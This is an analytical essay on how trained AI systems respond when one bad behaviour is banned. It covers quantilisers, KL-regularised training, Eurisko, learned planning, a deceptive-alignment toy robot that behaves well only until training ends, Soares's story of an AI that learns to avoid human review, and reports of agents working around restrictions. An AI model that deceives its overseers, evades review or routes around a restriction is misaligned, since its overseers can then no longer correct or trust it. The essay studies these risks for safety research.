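The two Asimov cases need the least. Each depends on one gap, which the designers could close by restoring the missing clause or by having robots test drinks. The others need nearly everything in the table, plus an AI that searches hard enough to select the high-scoring neighbour. Search procedures differ greatly in this respect.

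### Maximisers, satisficers and quantilisers

In a simple example, an AI has four options. Its base policy, meaning its behaviour before reinforcement training, gives each option a probability. An objective that counts only happiness gives each one a score.

| Option | Base probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 0.90 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.085 | 0 |
| Give people heroin | 0.01 | 5 |
| Give people cocaine | 0.005 | 4.9 |

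A maximiser ignores the base probabilities. It gives people heroin, and after a ban on heroin it gives them cocaine, even though jokes are 180 times as likely as cocaine under the base policy.

A *satisficer* accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would accept jokes, heroin or cocaine, so it chooses whichever it comes to first. If it starts with the most familiar option, it tells jokes and the ban never matters. With a threshold of 3, it gives people heroin and then cocaine, just as a maximiser does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the well-known objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. In the heroin story, that would be another version of the plan to build a separate machine.

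The same page summarises a paper by Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, who proposed the *quantiliser* as a more precise kind of satisficer. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from those. It is unlikely to choose a bizarre way of reducing cancer rates, such as giving people a different fatal illness, even if a faulty objective scores that highly. It can also avoid building a maximiser, provided the base distribution gives that action a low probability.

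With q at 0.1, the top tenth of the example contains heroin (0.01), cocaine (0.005) and enough jokes to make up the remaining 0.085. Dividing each by 0.1 gives probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A heavy penalty on heroin moves it to the bottom of the ranking. The top tenth now contains cocaine (0.005) and jokes (0.095), so the quantiliser still gives people cocaine 5% of the time, while the probability of jokes rises from 85% to 95%.

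The probability of choosing cocaine does not rise, because it is already at its limit. A quantiliser never picks an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*). With a base probability of 0.005 and q = 0.1, the limit for cocaine is 5%, and banning another action cannot raise it.

Taylor's cost bound follows from the same limit. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantiliser's probability and c(a) the cost of the action, which is never negative. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q,

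expected cost = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

A quantiliser that uses the top tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that uses the top hundredth has at most 100 times. If drugging people counts as 100 units of harm, the base distribution's expected harm is 1.5, because it drugs people 1.5% of the time. For the top-tenth quantiliser, it is 15 before the ban and 5 afterwards.

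A stricter quantiliser behaves more like a maximiser. With q at 0.01, it gives people heroin every time before the ban and cocaine half the time afterwards. Repetition is also a problem, because an AI with a 5% chance of giving people cocaine each time it chooses is more than 99% likely to do so at least once in 100 choices. Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games, and their safety always depends on the base distribution.

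Carey's analysis further limits the guarantee, which gives useful protection if the objective leaves out harms, so that the score is too high, but not if it also leaves out unlimited benefits. He tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In pinball, for instance, players can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which he treated as unwanted. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximise the score earned a high score but did poorly by the true measure, and the quantilisers did better. However, plain imitation of human players did somewhat better than the quantilisers in two tasks, including pinball, the only one the guarantee covered.

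### The optimum of KL-regularised training

Developers often train language models by rewarding high scores and penalizing the model for moving away from its base policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new policy p and a base policy p₀, it is the sum of p(x)·ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over all options x. It is zero when the two policies are the same, and large when the new policy often picks something that the base policy almost never would.

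If r(x) is the score of option x and b is the price of moving away, training tries to maximise

Σ p(x)·r(x) − b · KL(p, p₀).

The best possible policy has a simple formula:

p\*(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = b·ln(p\*(x)/p₀(x)) + b·ln Z. Put this into the quantity that training maximises, and the base policy cancels out, leaving

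b·ln Z − b · KL(p, p\*).

The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is greatest when the divergence is zero, so the best choice of p is p\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole sequences of an agent's steps, so x can be a long plan as well as a single action.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula by treating the base policy as a prior belief about what a good answer looks like and the reward as evidence that updates it. On this reading, a ban works like ruling out a suspect in a crime. The remaining suspects all become more likely to be guilty, and their odds relative to one another stay the same.

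The formula confirms this. For any two options x and y,

p\*(x)/p\*(y) = (p₀(x)/p₀(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/b).

Nothing in this ratio refers to a third option. A ban on heroin reduces heroin's probability to zero and makes Z smaller, which multiplies every other probability by the same factor. Here are the figures for the example with b at 1:

| Option | Base probability × exp(score) | Before the ban | After the ban |
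|---|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 0.90 × 2.718 = 2.446 | 52% | 76% |
| Do nothing | 0.085 × 1 = 0.085 | 2% | 3% |
| Give people heroin | 0.01 × 148.4 = 1.484 | 32% | 0% |
| Give people cocaine | 0.005 × 134.3 = 0.671 | 14% | 21% |

The AI is about 3.6 times as likely to choose jokes as cocaine, both before and after the ban. Cocaine becomes more likely after the ban, as in the stories, but the probability of jokes rises more. The chance that the AI drugs anybody falls from 46% to 21%, so the ban achieves much of what the programmers wanted.

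If b is reduced to 0.25, the penalty for moving away from the base policy is a quarter as large. Before the ban, the AI gives people heroin about 75% of the time and cocaine about 25%. After the ban, it gives them cocaine nearly 100% of the time, because the odds of cocaine against jokes are about 33,000 to 1. The AI still gives people a drug almost every time, as a maximiser would.

How likely cocaine is depends heavily on b. A policy of always giving people cocaine has a KL penalty of b × ln(1/0.005), or about 5.3 times b. When b is 1, this penalty is more than cocaine's score of 4.9, but when b is 0.25, it is only 1.3. After the ban on heroin, cocaine becomes more likely than jokes once b falls below about 0.75.

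| Chooser | Heroin before the ban | Cocaine before | Cocaine after | Jokes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Satisficer (threshold 1, most familiar option first) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| KL optimum, b = 1 | 32% | 14% | 21% | 76% |
| KL optimum, b = 0.25 | 75% | 25% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

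Unlike a quantiliser, the KL optimum has no limit on how much it can raise an option's probability, so a high enough score can make any option likely if its base probability is above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes a related point about soft-max choice, which uses the same exponential rule but favours no option at the start. When some of the rewards are wrong, soft-max choice has no guarantee as good as a quantiliser's.

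The formula does not include similarity to heroin. Cocaine gains from the ban because of its high score, and an equally likely option that scored 4.9 for some unrelated reason would gain exactly as much. Similarity matters only if similar options tend to have similar scores, which is Armstrong's reason for expecting the replacement to resemble the forbidden action.

The number of neighbours also matters, whereas a maximiser needs only one. Suppose there are ten drugs like cocaine, each with a base probability of 0.005, and that the extra probability is taken from jokes. With b at 1, the AI gives people one of the ten about 74% of the time after the ban on heroin. Further bans would gradually reduce this to about 22% when one drug was left. A maximiser would go on drugging people until the programmers had banned the last one.

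Plans that the base policy would hardly ever produce are much harder to make likely. Suppose the base probability of altering people's brains is one in a billion. With b at 1, that plan would need a score of about 21.6 to become as likely as telling jokes. With b at 0.25, it would need about 6.2, only slightly more than heroin's score. The ending of the heroin story and the tiny smiling faces both depend on such plans, so they need a much weaker tie to the base policy, or a much higher score, than the switch to cocaine does.

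### How far real training follows the formula

Real training only approximates this optimum. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes training as approximately solving the problem of updating the base policy. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that the result holds as training converges, and that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its base.

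The approximation is likely to be worst for rare options. The formula includes every possible option, but training can reward only those the model produces. If a plan has a one in a billion chance of appearing in any one attempt, a million attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of including it, however well it would score. The model might still reach it through a series of less unusual steps that each earned a reward.

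Developers can also add a search after training. In the best-of-N method, a model writes N answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If the four options in the example were answers and heroin carried a heavy penalty, the system would choose cocaine whenever it appeared among the N answers. The chance that it appears is about 5% for 10 answers, 39% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. So the same model with the same ban could seem fairly safe or behave almost like a maximiser, depending only on how many answers it wrote.

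*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a way to reduce this danger. Best-of-N is vulnerable because the reward model may be accurate only for the model's typical answers, so the method deducts points from atypical ones. A deduction of more than 3.9 would rank cocaine below jokes, even if nobody had thought to ban it. With this method, an option just outside a ban can lose points, contrary to the second tacit assumption. But the deduction depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how much it resembles heroin, so an excellent new kind of joke would lose points too.

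### Christiano and Yudkowsky on what people will build

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano doubts that anyone sensible would build a maximiser with a list of exceptions, and not only because patches are weak. He thinks that if people want a system to serve something they can't define explicitly, they will have to build one that doesn't maximise any explicit definition, with or without exceptions. He expects reasonable researchers to work on designs that could succeed, or that fail for subtle reasons.

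Christiano therefore interprets other people's scepticism more generously than Yudkowsky does. When an AI researcher says that nearest unblocked strategies are not a problem, Yudkowsky may think the researcher hasn't understood the difficulty. Christiano suggests that the researcher may not expect sophisticated AI systems to be agents that pursue explicit goals.

Yudkowsky still expects advanced agents to maximise over rich spaces, and he predicts that Christiano will cite "approval agents" as a counterexample. These agents take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly, instead of pursuing an outcome in the world. Yudkowsky bets that they too will turn out to maximise at some point, once somebody specifies their architecture in more detail.

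He has a point, since taking the most highly rated action is a form of maximising. But the four choosers suggest that the answer need not be yes or no. An approval agent that picks the highest rated of ten ordinary suggestions is doing something very different from one that searches a billion plans. Christiano's position is safer for the first agent than for the second, and competition might push developers from the first towards the second. For Yudkowsky's prediction to hold, the maximising step must be strong enough to overcome whatever ties the system to ordinary behaviour.

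### Eurisko as a real case

Lenat's Eurisko, the program that helped design fleets for a naval wargame, is a real case that fits most of these assumptions. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains how it worked. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship had about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. Eurisko altered a fleet, simulated a battle against the previous version, compared the winner with the loser and tried to draw general lessons. The alterations were random at first, but later these lessons guided them.

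Eurisko started with about 20 large ships, close to the fleet the game's designers had calculated to be best. The fleet that won the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. It also had a tiny, agile ship that enemies could hardly ever hit. If the battle went badly, this ship could hold the front line while the others withdrew for repairs. The directors then changed the rules and, among other things, prohibited repairs. Eurisko searched again, and its new fleet won in 1982.

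Some of Eurisko's tricks exploited small details of the rules. When a ship's crew suffered a hit, the rules reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko clearly searched by results in a rich domain, its goal stayed the same after the rule changes, and nothing penalised a design for resembling an illegal one. The third precondition is less straightforward. Winning was as exactly defined for Eurisko as checkmate is for a chess program, but the directors wanted fleets that made sense as fleets, and their rules didn't fully specify this.

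The case fits the word "nearest" less well, because most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Some general lessons carried over, especially Eurisko's rule that the best choice was usually a nearly extreme one. In a companion paper, Lenat describes the closer substitute from the first section, the damaged ship that sank itself once new rules had made swapping ships slower. New exploits followed the rule changes in both cases, but only the self-sinking ship closely resembled the exploit it replaced.

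It is also uncertain how much of the search Eurisko did. Lenat ran the program overnight and reviewed the results each morning, removing rules he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. He says the program produced all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. But according to the companion paper, it found one powerful tactic, fighters that could travel to the battle without a carrier, more or less by accident and didn't properly recognise its importance.

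Others give the program a different share of the credit. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* credits Eurisko with discovering its own design principles, with some help from Lenat. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* thinks Lenat himself probably won, using Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. If so, the tournaments are closer to the tariff case, in which people who understood the rules looked for ways round them.

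Lenat attributed part of the success to Eurisko's lack of common sense, which left it with few preconceptions about what makes a good fleet. Most of the other players borrowed from real warfare and entered about 20 large ships, although the runner-up in 1981 had a less extreme version of Eurisko's fleet. A quantiliser that picked from the top tenth of these players' designs would usually have entered large ships too, and would hardly ever have sunk one of its own ships.

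## Do trained neural networks search in that way?

Lenat could follow Eurisko's search by reading its results each morning. A neural network is harder to read, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody writes a search procedure into them. Suppose an AI built on such a network is forbidden to recommend heroin and starts recommending cocaine. The search that found cocaine could have taken place in any of three ways:

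- **Training search.** The training procedure adjusts the weights and keeps the changes that raise the score. Recommending cocaine happened to score well, so training strengthened it. The network never had to compare cocaine with anything.
- **Learned planning.** While working out its next word or move, the network represents later steps and lets them influence its choice.
- **Run-time search.** The finished system reasons at length, writes many answers and picks one, or tries something, fails and tries again.

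The AI in the heroin story does all of this at once, but a real system might do only some of it. If a system searches only during training, the search ends when training does, so testers have a fair chance of seeing any bad replacement it found. A system that searches at run time can find a new one after release, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears.

### What training can strengthen

In reinforcement training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. The procedure can't reward an answer that the model never writes.

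Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. One model, which already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the task. A smaller model, which started at about 0.5%, never did. If training drew eight answers at a time, the first model would have a 25% chance of producing the quotation at least once, and the second a 4% chance.

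Those two models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the starting probability. The researchers isolated it in a further test by giving some models extra training that made the quotation more likely and training others to avoid it almost completely. The first group then learned quickly, but the second got no reward and learned nothing.

The failures depended on an all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, with more credit for answers that needed fewer single-character changes to match the quotation. They report that models can learn behaviour they had hardly ever produced before if this reward is detailed and accurate enough.

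This matters for the heroin story because its objective, felt happiness, comes in degrees. Each small step towards a very unlikely plan could therefore earn a slightly higher score.

### The dispute over new abilities

If training can strengthen only what a model already does, a penalised model can turn only to behaviours the base model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the usual method of training models to reason has this limit. In this method, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a maths problem, and rewards the correct ones.

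They measured ability by *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for a large k. This happens if, for example, a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises one to 90% but lowers the other to zero.

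| Model | First problem | Second problem | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 99.9% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

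Lucky guesses could explain some of the correct answers that base models reached only after many attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of 25 such problems, the base model produced at least one valid solution to 24. The researchers also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained model's solutions. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand the range of problems it could solve.

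Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms without the KL penalty described in the last section, and the trained models still fell behind their base models. Training a model on its own answers can apparently be enough, without that penalty, to keep it within its old repertoire.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline in pass@k but dispute what it means. Training commonly draws eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and at that rate it is practically certain to succeed within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model gives, which may make it fail on other problems.

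In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter maths model went through its training set 20 times. Between the fifth time and the twentieth, its average pass@1 on two sets of difficult problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, which hid the gain. When the researchers trained only on problems where none of the eight answers was correct, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder tests.

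This is good evidence that a falling total can hide new successes, but weaker evidence that the successes were beyond the base model. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Some of the samples are also small. On the 2025 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, the researchers' improved method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems.

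When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, the improved method penalises them all and rewards nothing. Making those answers less likely must make others more likely, and some of the others may be correct. Penalising a banned behaviour can therefore also make the model more likely to do something else, which might be telling a joke or using another drug.

Agents that use tools may gain more from training, because they can combine steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to look up answers with a search tool. Some questions required two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77. The trained model solved 81, which included all but one of those 77 and five that the base model had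 missed.

If each of those six changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The comparison with a model trained by imitation is more convincing. That model learned from expert examples of the same training questions and solved only 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model couldn't, and failed one that it could. Zhai and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better use of the information found, not to new kinds of search. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from the same month, still describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached".

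Training can appear to give a model a new ability when it has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the plan about 0.6% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the plan about 35% of the time.

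Training can reinforce a multi-step strategy only if the model attempts the steps in the right order. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some models performed every operation reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for training to reward. They began to improve after a modest number of worked examples.

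The dispute therefore seems to be partly about what the base model can already do. A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a rough consensus that training sharpens what a model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Most of these experiments used small models and problems with checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about how much new behaviour training can produce in the largest systems.

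Training search easily explains the switch from heroin to cocaine in the stories. A model that sometimes recommends one drug probably sometimes recommends another, and a reward for pleasure would strengthen both. Altering everyone's brains is harder to explain, because it is a long plan with many unfamiliar steps. An AI could have learned the neurology, engineering and politics and still not combine them, as happened with Qu's models, which had every part they needed. But a base model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including crime novels and probably the heroin story, so its repertoire is much wider than a helpful assistant's behaviour suggests.

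### Does the network want the reward?

The stories also assume that the AI pursues the objective it was given. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a network trained by the usual reinforcement learning methods does not aim to maximise reward. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not have involved pursuing reward.

Turner imagines someone who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish, pick it up and look for a bin. Later the robot learns that the button delivers the reward and that it could press the button itself, but its training hasn't strengthened any interest in the button. It may even have a reason to avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor.

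Turner argues that selecting networks that earn high rewards doesn't necessarily favour those that want reward, and supports this with the comparison to evolution that Yudkowsky and Soares also use. Suppose a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room. Training then selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things, so the rewards alone can't show which the robot has learned.

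His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. He wrote in 2025 that he had not understood how much a language model's earlier training affects the argument. The text used in that training discusses rewards, so before the model receives any, it may already have thoughts about reward that later training can strengthen. He also distinguishes pursuing reward for its own sake from reward hacking, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A model can reward hack without aiming for reward at all.

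If Turner is right, a network rewarded for cheering people up would contain a collection of tendencies that had cheered people up in training, not the happiness function from Yudkowsky's story. It would be much less likely to leap to altering brains, but it might still offer cocaine. A learned tendency to offer drugs to unhappy people could survive a penalty on heroin, much as Yudkowsky's early chess program might keep throwing away its queen in a different direction.

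In 2019, a series of posts and a paper about learned optimisers by Evan Hubinger and colleagues had made the more worrying argument that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. They called the rule used in training the *base objective* and the goal inside the network the *mesa-objective*. The two might differ, because training scores only the network's behaviour.

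*Deceptive Alignment*, one of the posts, gives a toy example. Training rewards a robot for going to point A, but the robot wants to go to point B. It will face two rounds of training and then three rounds of use, during which nobody changes its weights. If it goes to B in the first round, training will make it go to A from then on, so it will reach B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in all three rounds of use. A robot that understood this and cared about future rounds would behave perfectly until training ended.

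The toy robot example requires the robot to have a goal that extends beyond its current task. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said in June 2026 that developers were using reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most. He thought models would more naturally learn to seek short-term reward than to form ambitious long-term goals. On that view, current training is less likely to produce something like the toy robot, although longer tasks would weaken the argument.

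Turner and Hubinger agree that a network's goals can differ from its reward, but their views predict different responses to a ban. A collection of tendencies would fall back on the next strongest one, good or bad. A learned optimiser would look for another way to reach its own goal. The designers may not know that goal, so they couldn't predict its next move from the scores, as we did with the maximiser. Turner's critics add that even a simple training procedure, which only strengthens successful behaviour, might still produce a network that plans. Several experiments have tested that possibility in games.

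### Planning inside a network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without that search to find out whether it looks ahead or relies only on rules of thumb for recognizing good positions.

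The network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board, so the researchers could see where it stored information. They found three kinds of evidence:

- Changing the values on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose.
- Some parts of the network carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones.
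- A simple program that read the internal values could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The first result is the most important because it shows that the network uses the information. A program might be able to read information from a network even if that information plays no part in the network's decisions. The 92% figure applies only to positions in which Leela finds a single best line of play. The researchers also chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does.

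Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. Its look-ahead varied greatly from one position to another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so it can apparently find a good move and then play a different one.

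That result suggests the stories could be wrong to assume that an AI will take a high-scoring option once it finds one. A trained network might instead follow a strong learned habit, which could as easily be bad as good. For example, an AI could in principle work out that cocaine would serve its goal and still tell jokes.

Sokoban provides a clearer example of planning. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the level impossible to finish. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined a network that had learned the game from rewards. They found an internal plan that influenced the network's actions and could be used to predict them about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walked in circles at the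 start, which gave it more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training encouraged this.

A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly explains how the network plans. Some of the network's internal values record the direction in which it will push a box from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the target squares, and it puts negative values at obstacles.

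Nobody built this planner into the network. Training reinforced successful play without giving the network a model of the game, so the critics are right that such training can produce planning. An obstacle also works like a small ban, since a path that can't go through one square has to go through another.

Both games have fixed rules, a small board and a goal that the network can see. The Sokoban network doesn't have to work out what its designers would mind, because the walls fully specify where a box can't go. The ban on heroin, by contrast, doesn't cover everything people don't want. These experiments support the claim that networks can learn to plan, but they can't show what a planning network would do with a gap in a rule.

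Evidence from language models is more limited. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal values already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" inside the network, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

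This is a nearest unblocked strategy in a harmless setting. But the model was already considering "habit", and it was planning only one line of verse. The researchers also blocked the word directly instead of training the model not to use it. Training it to avoid "rabbit" might also have made it avoid other rhymes or the names of other animals.

### Search while the system runs

A system can also search by running the same network many times, as the best-of-N method does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts are most useful for problems a model solves only occasionally, and that ordinary training can stop the model from solving them at all.

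That loss could help a ban work. If training makes a model's behaviour less varied, some of its rare and bizarre plans will probably disappear too, and drawing more answers won't bring them back. But the training in these experiments removed rare correct answers unintentionally, so designers couldn't count on it to remove dangerous plans and keep useful ones.

Retrying works better than guessing independently because each failure provides information. Suppose a task can be done in ten ways, nine of which are blocked. Ten independent guesses have a 65% chance of finding the open one, while an agent that remembers its failures is certain to find it within ten attempts and needs five or six on average. The agent needs only an unfinished task and a tendency to keep going, not a clever plan or a strong preference for the forbidden option.

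Training can strengthen that tendency. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that reinforcement training on multi-step tasks can extend an agent's abilities. The gains come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not from consistently better individual actions, and they may shrink or reverse when the agent is allowed fewer steps. Recovering from errors is useful when a web page fails to load, but an agent may also treat a deliberate restriction as an error to recover from.

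OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its earlier models stopped when a restriction blocked them, while a new model built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way round the restriction. The company also found that its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, so in some of these cases the model may have forgotten the restriction rather than evaded it.

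This is the most direct evidence that real systems do something like what the thought experiments describe, and it comes from a developer that had reason to prefer a tamer result. But the company selected which incidents to report and didn't say how often they happened. The incidents also don't show that the model was maximising anything. An agent that tries one option after another until something works is a satisficer, as defined in the last section. It would find a way round a restriction if the task required one, but would have no reason to if it could finish the task by acceptable means.

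### "Deep Deceptiveness"

The AI in Nate Soares's *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) is more like these systems than the AIs in the older stories are. It is a trained network with many useful habits of thought and smaller goals that depend on its current task, and nobody has given it an explicit utility function. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has learned to stop any line of thought that starts to become deceptive, a reaction Soares calls a flinch.

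The AI is designing experiments for a biology laboratory. It notices that the laboratory responds more slowly to unusually long instructions. The delay comes from people reviewing them, but the AI can't think about this, because thinking about how to avoid review would trigger a flinch. From the unexplained delays, it calculates a more than 1% chance that the laboratory will be locked up for 200 years, and it has learned to avoid large accidents.

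The story then proceeds as follows:

- One part of the AI's reasoning investigates which instructions cause delays. It keeps stalling as it gets close to the truth.
- Another part, whose job is to keep the work moving, notices the stalling and treats it as an ordinary fault.
- It tries a method that has solved many other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there. The laboratory and its staff become points and lines in a diagram.
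- The AI searches the diagram and finds a way of sending its instructions that makes careful review less likely. No flinch occurs, because the AI learned its flinches from thoughts about people, not from diagrams.
- When it translates the solution back, it discovers that there are thoughts it has been unable to have, and it begins to investigate why.

Soares argues that deceiving the operators really would help the AI with its task. This is a fact about the AI's situation, and a system that is good at finding useful facts may discover it in many ways. Developers can train the AI to avoid obvious deception without making it much less useful, but they can't train it not to look at problems from new angles without making it useless.

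He sees two solutions in principle. Developers could ensure that deception would not help the AI, or they could ensure that its habits of thought never combine to let it discover that deception would help. He thinks the second would take a far deeper understanding of the AI's thinking than people expect to need. He also calls the story "unlikely, implausible, overly-specific" and means it only as an example of a general problem.

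Some of its steps have much better support than others.

| Step in the story | Evidence from trained systems | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces planning that nobody designed | The chess and Sokoban networks | Good, in games |
| The AI treats a restriction as an obstacle and keeps trying | OpenAI's account of its long-running model | Real cases, but no rates |
| It combines familiar skills in a way it never practised | Gains on linked searches in Zhai and colleagues' agents, but failures in Qu's small models | Mixed |
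| Its flinches don't carry over to an abstract version of the problem | None of these experiments tested an aversion in this way | Open |
| It notices its own flinches and starts to investigate them | None of these experiments looked for this | Open |

The argument depends mostly on the step about flinches. In a distantly related experiment, Zhai and colleagues trained a model on search questions, and its maths score stayed at 84 out of 100. The effects of training can evidently stay within one kind of task. But they were measuring a skill, and an aversion might spread more widely. To find out, researchers have to penalise a trained network for one behaviour and see what happens to similar behaviours.

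Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked why the nearest strategy that avoids the flinches should be a translation into diagrams, "instead of something far more mundane". Soares thought this was a good question but did not settle it.

The search that training performs could lead an AI to avoid oversight. Suppose developers reward the AI for finishing experiments quickly, and short instructions happen to escape review. The AI will sometimes send short instructions by chance, finish sooner and earn a higher reward. Training will strengthen the habit, and after a while the AI will rarely send anything that people check. It will have avoided oversight without making a plan, drawing a diagram or having a deceptive thought, so the flinches would not be triggered.

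## What happens when a trained network is penalised for one bad behaviour?

Armstrong's cleaning robot breaks a blue vase after its programmers forbid it to break white ones, because it applies the ban exactly as they wrote it. The designers of a trained network deduct points when it breaks a white vase instead of writing a ban. Training then adjusts the network's weights, which may also change how it behaves around blue vases. It might learn to avoid white vases, all vases, anything fragile, or just the room where the accident happened.

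One commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* expected a penalised network to learn a broad rule. Networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". If the network also had to learn to predict its penalties, it would probably predict similar penalties for similar actions, which would make actions just outside the ban less attractive too. In the thought experiments, by contrast, a ban doesn't make the actions outside it any less attractive to the agent.

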